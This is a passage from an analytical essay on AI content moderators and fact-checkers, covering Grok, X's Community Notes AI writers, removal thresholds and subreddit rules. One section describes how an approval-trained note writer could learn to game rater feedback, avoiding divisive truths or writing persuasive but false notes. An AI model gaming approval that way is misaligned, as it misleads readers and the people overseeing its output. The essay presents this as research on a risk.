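Training GPT-3.5 on survey answers to 40 claims made it match the survey much better, but its averages then failed the arithmetic check more often. These models are old, and current ones may do better. The study also compared men and women judging harm, not political camps judging truth. An operator can test a current model by surveying a few dozen members of each community and comparing their answers with the model's. Until a model passes that comparison, its simulated answers are a guess about what members think and shouldn't count as their consent.

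### Reducing the bias

Hiding the author's identity has the clearest support. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), Germani and Spitale had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 topics, sometimes with an invented author and sometimes with none. With no author, the models agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time, according to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. When the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed with them less. On geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement fell by as much as 75 percent.

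The experiment measured how much models agreed with a text, not whether they judged it to be true. But *Unequal Verdicts* found a similar problem with truth verdicts, so a moderator should normally judge a claim before it learns who posted it. Sometimes the author is part of the evidence. A notice about voting is more credible when it comes from the election office, and a known satirist's post may not be a claim at all. The moderator can first judge the claim without the name, then look at the name and, if the verdict changes, record why.

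Retrieving sources makes models more accurate, but it can introduce a new political bias. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. They scored the models from 0 to 1, giving each rating equal weight. Models without search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, partly because PolitiFact has six ratings to choose from, and even fact-checkers disagree about the middle ones. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited anything.

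When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, scores rose by 233 percent on average, and the best model reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models could succeed by finding the right summary and copying the verdict. This is useful for claims a fact-checker has already examined, but it doesn't help with a new rumour in one town. The scores are also much weaker evidence that models can weigh raw sources.

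DeVerna and colleagues also found that the GPT models with search mostly cited highly rated, left-leaning sources, even with PolitiFact excluded. Dai, Cao and colleagues, in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found that models tend to cite left-leaning news sources too. Either the models are biased, or reliable reports on these claims are more common in left-leaning outlets. A moderator can often avoid this problem by citing the original record instead of a news report.

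Comparing several models is useful mainly when they disagree. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to study partisanship, then repeated the analysis with four models that have different reported political leanings, including Grok and DeepSeek. The main findings held, which makes it less likely that one model's political bias had produced them. But models from different companies can make the same mistake. In Yang and Menczer's study, the models' ratings of news sites correlated at 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with experts' ratings. If three models rate a post false, the operator therefore has much less evidence than three independent opinions would provide. If the models disagree, the operator should send the post to a person.

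Yang and Menczer also tried to balance a single model by averaging the ratings it gave when told to rate as a Democrat and as a Republican. The average was usually more accurate than either role alone, but telling the model to rate as an Independent worked about as well.

A moderator can also state its standard of proof before it looks at the evidence. Germani and Spitale give similar advice in a piece published by idw, a German science news service. They suggest scoring a text separately for evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments, though they haven't measured how much this helps. The separate scores give an operator something to inspect. For the burglary post, the moderator could write down what evidence would show that the hostel caused the rise, then check whether it would require the same evidence from someone who credited the hostel with a fall in burglaries.

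## Whether the model should rule or only propose

Hiding authors' names and comparing several models can make an AI moderator less biased, but it will still make mistakes. The operator has to decide whether the model's verdicts go straight to users or need people's approval first. X uses both designs. Grok answers anyone who tags it, without human review. AI note writers only draft corrections, which Community Notes raters must approve.

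### Answers within a minute

*Fact-check?* examined how both systems handled 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026, with questions such as "is this true?" Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Seven months later, 84.4 percent of the posts had no note of any kind, and only 3.3 percent had one on display. The median displayed note had appeared 7.3 hours after the first question.

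Those 59 seconds are counted from when someone asks Grok. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that users who asked Grok to verify a post did so a median of six hours after it appeared. If someone writes "voting has been moved to Wednesday" at 7 a.m., a typical request would come at about 1 p.m. Users had still called on Grok before the note appeared on 85.7 percent of the posts that eventually got a helpful note.

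But few people see Grok's answers. The median reply in that study had 44 views and no likes or reposts, while a displayed note appears directly under the post. An answer from Grok therefore probably does less than a note to slow a rumour when it is correct, and misleads fewer people when it is wrong.

Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which notes can't do. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes calling the questioned posts accurate, and X displayed none of them. According to *Fact-check?*, X's scoring code gives helpful status only to notes that call a post misleading. Twitter stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022, after raters often marked them as unnecessary. It began rating them again later that year but still withheld helpful status. X says it plans to change this.

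Raters might now welcome the change. On the questioned posts, they rated confirming notes as helpful 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 50.0 percent for notes marking a post as misleading. For now, a parent who doubts a doctor's accurate post about the measles vaccine can ask Grok to confirm it but will never see a confirming note.

### How far to trust Grok's answers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted nearly 1.7 million English-language requests for fact-checks that X users made to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's public replies agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another (64.0 percent). In an updated analysis that *Fact-check?* cites, Grok 3 agreed with fact-checkers 57.9 percent of the time,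 almost as often as they agreed with one another. These percentages may understate how accurate Grok is today, because Grok 3 is now an old model and no model can agree with all the fact-checkers when they contradict one another.

The two chatbots also contradicted each other. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 percent, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

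Users often can't check Grok's reasoning. Only 30.4 percent of the answers in *Fact-check?* named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. ASL19 found that when people asked about images from the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok missed some manipulated material but got other cases right, and a reader who sees only "reports confirm this" can't tell which answers are good.

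An early experiment suggested that a model's fact-checks could make readers' judgment worse. DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. According to PsyPost, some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which labelled each headline "true", "false" or "unsure". People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did.

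That model is long obsolete, and later results are better. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Chatbots built to lean left or right also shifted readers' trust in headlines, even when the reader had the opposite politics. But operators still face a risk seen in the early experiment, which is that readers can mistake a model's uncertainty for weak support. A model that says "I can't verify this" should also explain what evidence is missing.

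Reactions also depend on party and on which model answers. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users were more likely to be Democrats. Survey participants' responses split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Research on AI fact-checks in general is mixed. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reported on two experiments from the 2020 and 2022 news cycles in which AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, found that AI fact-checks reduced Republicans' engagement with false posts more than traditional ones did.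 Both may be right, since the first result concerns belief and the second engagement. An operator can't assume that a community will find a machine more neutral than a person.

### Drafts that people must approve

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue for the second design, in which models can write notes but only people rate them. They say people's trust in Community Notes depends on who rates the notes, not on who writes them. Several members of the team work on Community Notes, and X has built its system this way.

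*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs it, so they are assessing their own product. But they have released the code for X's own AI writer, and X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check much of what they report.

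Outside developers can enter their own AI writers. Each writer must first pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent trial notes:

- At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links.
- A classifier must find at least 98 percent of them free of harassment and abuse.
- A small model trained on past ratings scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30 percent of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of notes that earned helpful status, and no more than 30 percent may score as low as the weakest twentieth.

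None of these checks tests whether a note is true. That depends on the writer's own research and on the raters.

Once admitted, a writer gets a daily quota based on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its notes that raters found helpful, minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total number of its recent notes. The main calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500.

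Successful writers can also choose from more posts. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with correction requests from several users. The largest has about 24,000, including posts that a user has only asked Grok about. Questions to Grok therefore affect which posts the note writers work on.

X's own note writer filters heavily. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and it drops more than four fifths of the posts in the largest feed. Two versions of Grok then look for evidence and write drafts, or decline to write. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, that repeat a recent failure, or whose sources don't match a picture or video in the post. After a note goes to raters, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it will probably fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

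In four weeks of June 2026, X's writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of the displayed ones, while its notes received only 22 percent of the ratings. The deletions partly explain the low share of ratings, since they remove failing notes before many people have rated them. They also allow a few early raters to keep a note from being displayed.

AI writers reach many posts that volunteers don't. Of the posts that got a helpful note in June, 42 percent had notes only from AI writers and 30 percent had notes only from people. Some volunteers may have seen a good AI note and decided not to write another. An operator that relied on AI writers alone would lose a large part of its coverage.

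### Outside tests of AI notes

Two outside evaluations seem to conflict on whether AI notes do better than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X displayed 18.0 percent of them, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months. X displayed 13.1 percent of its notes, compared with 18.0 percent of human notes on the same posts.

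The comparisons differ in ways that probably explain the gap. R Street Institute, a think tank that uses its results to argue against European-style regulation, compared AI notes with human notes on every kind of post, including obscure ones that attract few raters. But AI writers receive only posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but their AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post. Two thirds of the human notes on those posts came first, and human notes collected more ratings. When the researchers counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

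The AI notes also scored higher across the 108,169 individual ratings in that study. On a scale from 0 to 1, they led by about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language. The AI notes' lead was largest on topics such as health, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and small or absent on posts containing AI-generated content.

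In both evaluations, the main weakness was that the AI often wrote notes that raters said weren't needed, usually because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally. In one of R Street Institute's examples, a note correctly explained where a meme character came from, although the post was only a joke about it. Raters can stop a note like this, but an AI moderator that answered users directly would publish it.

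Raters have stopped more serious errors too. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found AI drafts that treated Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term, and raters approved none of them. But a draft can do harm without approval. In October 2025, an AI writer wrongly claimed that a video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. Only certain users could see the draft, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them. An operator can reduce this risk by showing raters the draft's sources and clearly labeling the draft as unapproved, with the label placed so that it appears in screenshots.

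### Too few raters

The approval design depends on people having time to rate notes. In June 2026, 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, effectively the minimum for helpful status. AI writers can produce far more drafts than volunteers can read, a risk Li and colleagues foresaw.

Grok may be making the shortage worse. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected participation in Community Notes if Grok had never launched on X. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else may have caused part of the drop, but people who get an answer from Grok in a minute have less reason to join a slower process.

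X has also tried a design between ruling and proposing. In its Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, Grok writes a draft and contributors suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and the notes generally improved with revision. X still displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, mainly because too few people rated them. Most of the collaborative notes were on posts that had no other note.

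The R Street Institute suggests adding AI raters, whose votes would count less than people's. That would clear the queue faster, but it would weaken the main argument for this design. If models both write notes and help approve them, a published note is no longer evidence that people from different camps accepted it. A model could instead sort the queue so that people see the most urgent drafts first.

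### Sources that bots can't open

Neither design works well if the model can't read the best evidence. DiResta's election bot can't open many official websites, and DiResta found the same problem with social media. An election official may explain a suspicious-looking video on Facebook or X, where anyone can read the explanation but the bot often can't. Outsiders have to pay for access to X's data or to Grok to read posts on X automatically.

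X's own writer can search posts, profiles, images and video on the platform. This gives it an advantage over an independent writer with less money, especially on a new rumour that officials have answered only in a post.

Relying on a journalist's report instead delays the correction and means citing a source that some readers distrust. A county could help by publishing its results and explanations on pages that bots can read. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving models a database of selected evidence, but points out that someone has to keep it up to date.

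### What the owner can change

A platform's owner has more direct influence over a model that rules than over one that only proposes. Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk called Grok's sourcing "terrible" and promised to overhaul the model. Grok has contradicted Musk's views, as in its high ratings of Zelensky, but nothing in the design guarantees it will keep doing so. If xAI changed which sources Grok trusts, the next user would get the changed answer, and no rater could block it.

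Raters limit this power over notes, because an owner who wanted to publish a slanted note would need approval from people on both sides. But an owner can still influence which corrections get proposed. In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI contributors were writing 50.3 percent of all visible notes, and described the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta had found that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the programme.

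If X's writer stopped covering a subject, many posts about it would probably go uncorrected, and users would notice only that there were fewer notes. Outsiders could look for such a gap in the public data by comparing the posts X's writer covers with those volunteers choose. They could make a similar comparison to find a change in Grok's answers only if someone had saved the earlier ones.

### Learning to win approval

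Even without interference from an owner, a writer that depends on approval may learn to avoid truths that divide people. Li and colleagues proposed training models on the community's feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft and use those predictions to estimate its bridging score. They warned that a simple version could produce bland, "optimally inoffensive" notes, or persuasive but false ones.

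X now trains one version of Grok on what raters have found helpful, and most of the system's filters also favour notes that are likely to win approval. The daily quota also lets a writer correct more posts if it avoids subjects that deadlock raters. If a writer submits 2,000 notes in two weeks and raters find 400 helpful and none unhelpful, its hit rate is 20 percent and it may write 500 notes a day. If it also submits 2,000 accurate notes about election rumours, and raters deadlock on all of them, its hit rate falls to 10 percent and its quota to 50 a day. Deleting the deadlocked notes wouldn't help, because deleted notes still count.

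There is some evidence against this worry. R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8 percent of AI notes about politics, compared with 5.7 percent of human ones, so careful wording may help corrections pass even on divisive subjects. But these figures cover only submitted notes, so they don't show how many election rumours the AI writers skipped. R Street Institute also acknowledges that X's filter, which rejects notes with one-sided support, blocks well-sourced notes about war and politics even when most raters like them.

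Approval also doesn't show that AI notes are more accurate. When raters in Li and Bakker's study gave a note an unfavourable or lukewarm rating, they were about as likely to mark it incorrect whether an AI or a human had written it. The AI notes were rated higher overall for other reasons, including better sources and a more neutral tone.

An operator should use raters' approval to improve how a model words its corrections, but not to decide which falsehoods it corrects. The operator can choose which posts to correct by their reach, their potential harm and the strength of the evidence. If raters deadlock on a note but an independent reviewer finds it accurate, the operator can also choose not to count it toward the writer's quota.

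The operator should require approval only for corrections published in the community's name under a post. It should let the model answer direct questions even while raters are deadlocked.

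## Matching the response to the claim and the community

After judging a claim false, an AI moderator still has to choose what to do about the post. Evidence settles whether the measles vaccine causes autism, but the decision to delete a parent's post about it also depends on how much harm the post could do, how much harm a wrong deletion would do, and which rules the group has accepted. A moderator that confuses judging the claim with choosing a response may call an unproven post false because it looks dangerous, or call a clearly false one "disputed" because deletion seems harsh.

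### The responses, from mildest to strongest

A moderator can:

- leave the post as it is
- add sources, so that readers see the evidence beside the post but no verdict
- label the post with a verdict, such as "false" or "missing context", and the reason for it
- down-rank the post, so that fewer people see it
- remove the post
- refer the post to a person

Referral comes last because it takes people's time, not because it is harsher on the author than removal. A moderator can combine referral with a milder step, such as down-ranking a post while someone checks it.

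Readers of a labelled post can still judge whether the label is fair, but removing the post makes a mistake harder to notice because they can no longer see it. Down-ranking is less drastic than removal but easier to hide, so the moderator should tell the author about it.

### When to act

Let p be the probability that a post is false. Let H be the harm that a response prevents if the post is false, and C the cost of the same response if the post is true. On average, acting prevents harm worth p × H and costs (1 − p) × C. Acting is worthwhile when the first amount is larger, which works out as:

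act when p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly removing a claim is as bad as wrongly leaving one up, the moderator should remove a claim when p is above 0.5. If a wrongful removal does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.9.

H is the harm that the response can still prevent, which may be much less than the harm the claim can do. If everyone in a group has already read a false post, deleting it prevents little harm, and a correction prevents more.

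C and H also differ between responses, so a moderator has to compare the responses with each other. Suppose labelling a certain post would prevent 4 units of harm if the post is false and cause 1 unit if it is true, while removing it would prevent 6 and cause 9. Removal is better than doing nothing once p passes 9/15, or 0.6. But compared with the label, removal prevents only 2 more units of harm and causes 8 more, so it is better only when p is above 8/10, or 0.8. If the operator compares removal only with doing nothing, the moderator will remove posts it should label, such as this one when p is 0.7.

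The same figures put the threshold for a label at 0.2. The formula covers actions, but a label is also a statement, so its wording has to match the evidence. A moderator can't call a post "false" when it thinks the post is probably true. At low probabilities, it can instead add sources or write that nobody has confirmed the claim.

Referring a post to a person is most useful when p is close to the threshold. If the removal threshold is 0.9 and p is 0.85, the moderator should leave the post up even though it is probably false, so a person who can find out for certain is very useful. If p is 0.99, the person would nearly always confirm the removal, and their time would be better spent on another post.

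Nobody can measure C and H exactly, but small changes in them matter less than using the same values for both sides' posts. The formula also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If only 70 percent of the posts the model rates at 0.9 are false, it will remove many that it should have left up, which is one reason to audit it.

### The effect of scale

When few posts are false, wrongful flags can outnumber rightful ones. The operator can check whether a flag passes the threshold for removal by calculating how likely a flagged post is to be false. Suppose a moderator scans 10,000 posts, of which 2 percent are false. It catches 95 percent of the 200 false posts, or 190, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,800, or 196. A flagged post then has only a 49 percent chance of being false. That isn't enough for removal even if wrongly removing a post is only as bad as leaving a false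 one up, though it may be enough for adding sources.

If the moderator wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of legitimate posts and still catches 190 false ones, it flags about 10 legitimate posts. About 95 percent of flagged posts are then false, which is above the 0.9 threshold.

The operator can also change which posts the model checks. Posts that users report are false much more often than the average post. If half of 10,000 reported posts are false, the first moderator, which wrongly flags 2 percent of true posts, flags 4,750 posts correctly and 100 wrongly, so about 98 percent of its flags are correct. The same model can therefore be reliable enough to remove reported posts but far too unreliable to remove posts it finds by scanning everything. An organised campaign can undo this advantage by reporting large numbers of true posts.

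### What people would remove

Since C and H depend on values, an operator might ask the public about them. In late 2021, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues gave 2,564 Americans 16 invented cases each (*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, 2023). In every case, an account had posted false or misleading claims about the Holocaust, an election, vaccines or climate change. The researchers varied who ran the account, how many followers it had, whether it had posted such claims before and what harm followed. Participants decided whether to remove the posts and whether to warn or suspend the account.

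They chose removal in 71 percent of the Holocaust denial cases, 69 percent of the election cases, 66 percent of the vaccine cases and 58 percent of the climate cases. Compared with no harm, severe harm raised the chance of removal by 9 percentage points and the chance of suspension by 19. A repeated offence raised the chance of removal by 4 points and the chance of suspension by 17. The account holder's identity and party made little difference.

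These answers broadly fit a rule that weighs harm. But people hardly distinguished between completely false posts and those that were only misleading. An operator should make that distinction, because removing a misleading post may hide a true fact, such as the 12 percent rise in burglaries.

The experiment probably overstates support for removal. Participants could either remove the posts or do nothing, so some who chose removal might have preferred a label. They also knew what harm had followed, which moderators seldom know. Kozyreva and colleagues recommend trying warning labels and other less intrusive measures first.

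On every topic, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which most people in both parties chose removal, and the only one on which the parties agreed about the facts. This might suggest that the parties would agree about removal if they agreed about what is false.

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two political headlines each and told them that fact-checkers had established that both were false. Democrats wanted the platform to remove a headline 69 percent of the time, and Republicans 34 percent. Democrats considered removal censorship 29 percent of the time, and Republicans 65 percent.

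Some people didn't believe the fact-checkers, and rated about a fifth of the headlines accurate. But when Appel and colleagues looked only at people who agreed that a headline was inaccurate, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Favouritism explains little of this gap. Democrats were somewhat more lenient towards headlines that suited their party, removing 64 percent of those and 75 percent of the rest, while Republicans treated both kinds alike.

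The headlines all attacked politicians, so the parties may disagree less about a false voting date. Party positions also change. Appel and colleagues cite a study from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats supported free speech more strongly than Republicans did. People can also overestimate how divided they are. *Illusory interparty disagreement*, an experiment with 3,357 Americans, found that partisans agree on which hate speech to censor but don't know it. An operator should ask its members what they want instead of inferring it from their politics.

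People who agree on the facts, then, may still disagree about sanctions. In the earlier table of evidence and agreement, a post can count as a plain falsehood while its removal counts as a value dispute. More evidence about vaccines won't persuade someone to support removal if they think platforms should leave false posts up. The operator has to choose the sanctions, publish them before a quarrel starts and apply them to every side. Its notices should state the verdict and the sanction in separate sentences, so that a reader who objects to the removal can still accept the correction.

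### Local rules and a site-wide floor

If people disagree about sanctions, the operator could let each group set its own. Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, has worked this way for years. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits. For each subreddit, they trained a program to predict what its moderators would remove, then ran that program on comments from all the other subreddits.

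Researchers identified 8 norms shared by nearly all the subreddits they studied, 21 enforced only by certain groups of subreddits, and 15 specific to single subreddits. The shared norms included bans on racist abuse and personal attacks, but none concerned false claims. This doesn't show that redditors tolerate false claims, because the researchers' software learned from wording, and a false claim can be worded exactly like a true one.

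Some subreddits removed comments that used Wikipedia or other web links to support an argument. Adding sources in such a group might break a local custom, even though it seems like the most harmless response. The moderator could instead send the links privately to whoever asked.

Local rules let a group pursue its own purpose. On the subreddit r/RoastMe, people post photographs of themselves and ask to be insulted, so a general ban on insults would close it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) notes that other subreddits explicitly permit vulgar or sexualised comments that most subreddits forbid. Members have chosen these groups and can leave. A bad local rule also does less damage than a bad site-wide rule, which affects everyone.

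The argument for a site-wide minimum standard that no group can opt out of is that false claims often hurt people outside the group. Members of r/RoastMe can agree to put up with insults because they are the ones who receive them, but a parents' forum can't accept the risk of a measles outbreak on behalf of a neighbour's baby who is too young for the vaccine. Members are also unlikely to report a false claim that everyone in the group believes.

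Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different posts. Groups should decide how to handle claims that mainly affect their own members, and the floor should cover serious harm to others. Reddit similarly requires every subreddit to follow site-wide policies and lets each add its own rules.

The list of claims banned in every community should be short. A claim belongs on it only if the evidence refutes it and it could do serious harm before a correction takes effect. False voting dates and dangerous medical instructions meet both conditions. The claim that the coronavirus was man-made, which Facebook banned in 2021, would not have qualified because the evidence had not refuted it.

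### How well models apply local rules

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 13,371 rule violations in 1,989 subreddits. A model reads a comment, the discussion around it and the subreddit's rules, then picks the rule the comment broke or answers "none". Half the comments broke no rule, so a model that always answered "none" would score 50 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 58 percent at best.

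The model did better on rules found almost everywhere, scoring 69 percent on civility and 63 percent on self-promotion. On rules about evidence, such as "give a source for factual claims", it scored 47 percent, which is lower than if it had always answered that there was no violation. A group that worries about falsehoods would naturally write rules of this type.

The test is strict, because picking the wrong rule counts as a complete failure. In one example from a subreddit about Santa Monica, a commenter accused someone of working for a businessman. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respect, but the correct one was a local rule against calling people paid shills. Removing the comment would have been correct, though the notice would have given the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the strongest models.

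AI moderators can also enforce permissive rules too strictly. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the same posts under different sets of rules. When GPT-4.1 applied rules for shopping reviews, which banned insults, 72 percent of the violations it reported were real. When it applied rules for an esports chat, which allowed most insults, only 51 percent were. Dong and colleagues suspect that models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. Their test covered abuse, not false claims, but a model might similarly remove an alarming post that a community has chosen to allow.

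Written rules leave out much of what moderators do. In *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), ChatGPT predicted removals no better when given a subreddit's rules than when given only its name. Past decisions seem to help more. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), models chose the right rule more often when given the most similar earlier cases from the same subreddit, especially where there were many cases to draw on. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for It*, found that models trained on moderation records also worked well for communities and rules that weren't in their training data.

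An operator should use a group's past decisions to teach a model how strict the group is, but not which claims are true. If the group's volunteers spent years deleting accurate posts about vaccines, a model that learned what is true from their decisions would keep deleting such posts.

Reddit now lets moderators introduce such rules gradually. Its Rules Hub uses language models to enforce rules by intent instead of by keyword, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Moderators choose which rules it enforces and whether it removes matches or queues them for review (Social Media Today). They can test a rule on old posts before turning it on, and read logs of what the system did (Android Authority, 2026). For any rule about evidence, a group should start by queuing matches, and allow removal only after its moderators have agreed with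 nearly all of the model's choices.

### What an operator may change

Operators usually set these rules by writing them into the model's instructions, which gives them less control than they may expect. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) explain in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that models give priority to the developer's instructions, so an operator's rule takes effect only if it is compatible with them. Even then, the model may not follow the rule every time. The paper concludes that models should only assist or supplement human decisions. This limit is sensible for most removals, but it would stop a model from answering a simple question when no volunteer is awake.

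An operator may reasonably decide:

- the moderator's tone, and whether it comments without being asked
- which local rules apply, and which responses it may use
- how confident it must be before using each response
- which subjects it won't discuss

An operator may not have the model assert falsehoods. Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty norms to whatever Claude itself asserts, so an operator that told Claude to label accurate vaccine posts "false" would be asking it to break them. A verdict under a post looks to readers like the moderator's real conclusion, unlike one-sided material written for debate practice.

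An AI moderator can follow an instruction not to discuss a topic without saying anything false about it. For example, the owner of a parents' forum may tell the model not to discuss vaccines. If a parent then asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, the model can reply that it doesn't answer vaccine questions in this forum and suggest asking a doctor. It can't reply that nobody knows, because that would be false.

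Operators also shouldn't be able to demand more proof from one side than the other, or to hide a removal from the author. A group's rules may be strict or lenient, but if they require sources for claims against vaccines, they have to require them for claims in favour too.

### Four posts in two groups

Suppose someone posts the four example sentences without sources in both the church group and the student group, and other members report them. The church group has asked the moderator to comment only on posts that someone reports or asks about. The student group hides factual claims until the author adds a source. The site-wide floor covers false voting information.

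| Post | Church group | Student group |
|---|---|---|
| "voting has been moved to Wednesday" | Remove and post the correct date | Remove and post the correct date |
| "the measles vaccine causes autism" | Label as false | Hide until the author adds a source, then label as false |
| "COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory" | Leave up and add sources | Hide until the author adds a source, then add the moderator's sources |
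| "abortion is murder" | Leave up | Leave up |

The moderator reaches the same verdict on each claim in both groups. Only the treatment differs, and only where a local rule applies.

Elections do occasionally move, and removing a genuine announcement would make people miss the vote. The moderator therefore has to check with the election office before it removes the first post. Once it has, the notice in both groups can read:

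> We removed a post saying that voting had moved to Wednesday. Voting is on Tuesday, as the county election office confirms on its website (link). We remove false voting dates in every group. If you have a newer announcement from the election office, you can reply here and a person will check it today.

The notice that replaces the post repeats the correct date because members who saw the rumour need it. A post that quotes the rumour to warn people should stay up.

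On the vaccine post, the label in the church group can read:

> This claim is false. Researchers in several countries have looked for a link between the measles vaccine and autism and haven't found one (links to the studies). The post stays up, and you can ask questions below.

The label links to studies instead of a health agency because some readers distrust the agencies. Removing the post would prevent a little more harm than labeling it, but would have much greater drawbacks. Members who believe the claim would see the moderator as an opponent, and a worried parent would lose the chance to read the answer. If the post told parents to refuse the vaccine during a local outbreak, the harm would be greater and removal might be justified.

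The student group's notice has to keep two reasons apart:

> We have hidden this post because it makes a factual claim without a source, and this group requires one. If you add a source, we will restore the post. We also checked the claim and found it false (links to the studies), so the post will carry a label.

The laboratory post gets no such verdict. In the church group, the moderator can add:

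> Nobody has established where the virus came from. Most of the scientific evidence points to animals at a market in Wuhan, but investigators lack records they need to rule out a laboratory accident (link to the World Health Organization group's report).

In the student group, the first notice should make clear that the moderator is not repeating Facebook's mistake:

> We have hidden this post because it makes a factual claim without a source. We haven't judged the claim false, and we apply the same rule to posts saying that the virus came from animals.

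The abortion post needs no public notice in either group, because even a neutral one would suggest that the author had done something wrong. The moderator can write privately to the person who reported it:

> We have left this post up. It expresses a moral view, which evidence can't prove or disprove. The group's rule against insulting other members still applies to the replies.

The moderator should give the same answer if someone in the church group reports "abortion is a basic right". Either group may limit the subject to a weekly thread, as long as the limit applies to both views. The student group's rule about sources is risky here because a model could mistake "abortion is murder" for a factual claim and hide it.

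### Appeals and changed verdicts

An author can dispute a decision only if the notice explains it in more detail than "this post broke our rules." Chandrasekharan and colleagues reproduce a notice from AutoModerator, Reddit's older rule-following bot. It lists the kinds of link the subreddit accepts, explains how to fix the post, states that a bot acted, and links to the human moderators. On r/changemyview, a subreddit for people who want their opinions challenged, a moderator usually replies to a removed comment and explains how to appeal, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019).

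A person should decide the appeal, and look at the post and the evidence before reading the model's reasons. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human review can correct. The study examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 mostly political subreddits, all from before ChatGPT's release, and found that moderators had taken opposite actions in about one case in seven. In 87 percent of these disputes, a bot acted first and a person last, and the person nearly always restored what the bot had removed. One bot deleted a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter was looking for "tren".

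A language model wouldn't make that mistake, but it has trouble with posts that divide people. The best of the six models that Alipour and colleagues tested matched the final decision noticeably less well when human moderators had disagreed with one another. Operators can test a new model on their own past disputes to learn which kinds of post it should refer to human moderators.

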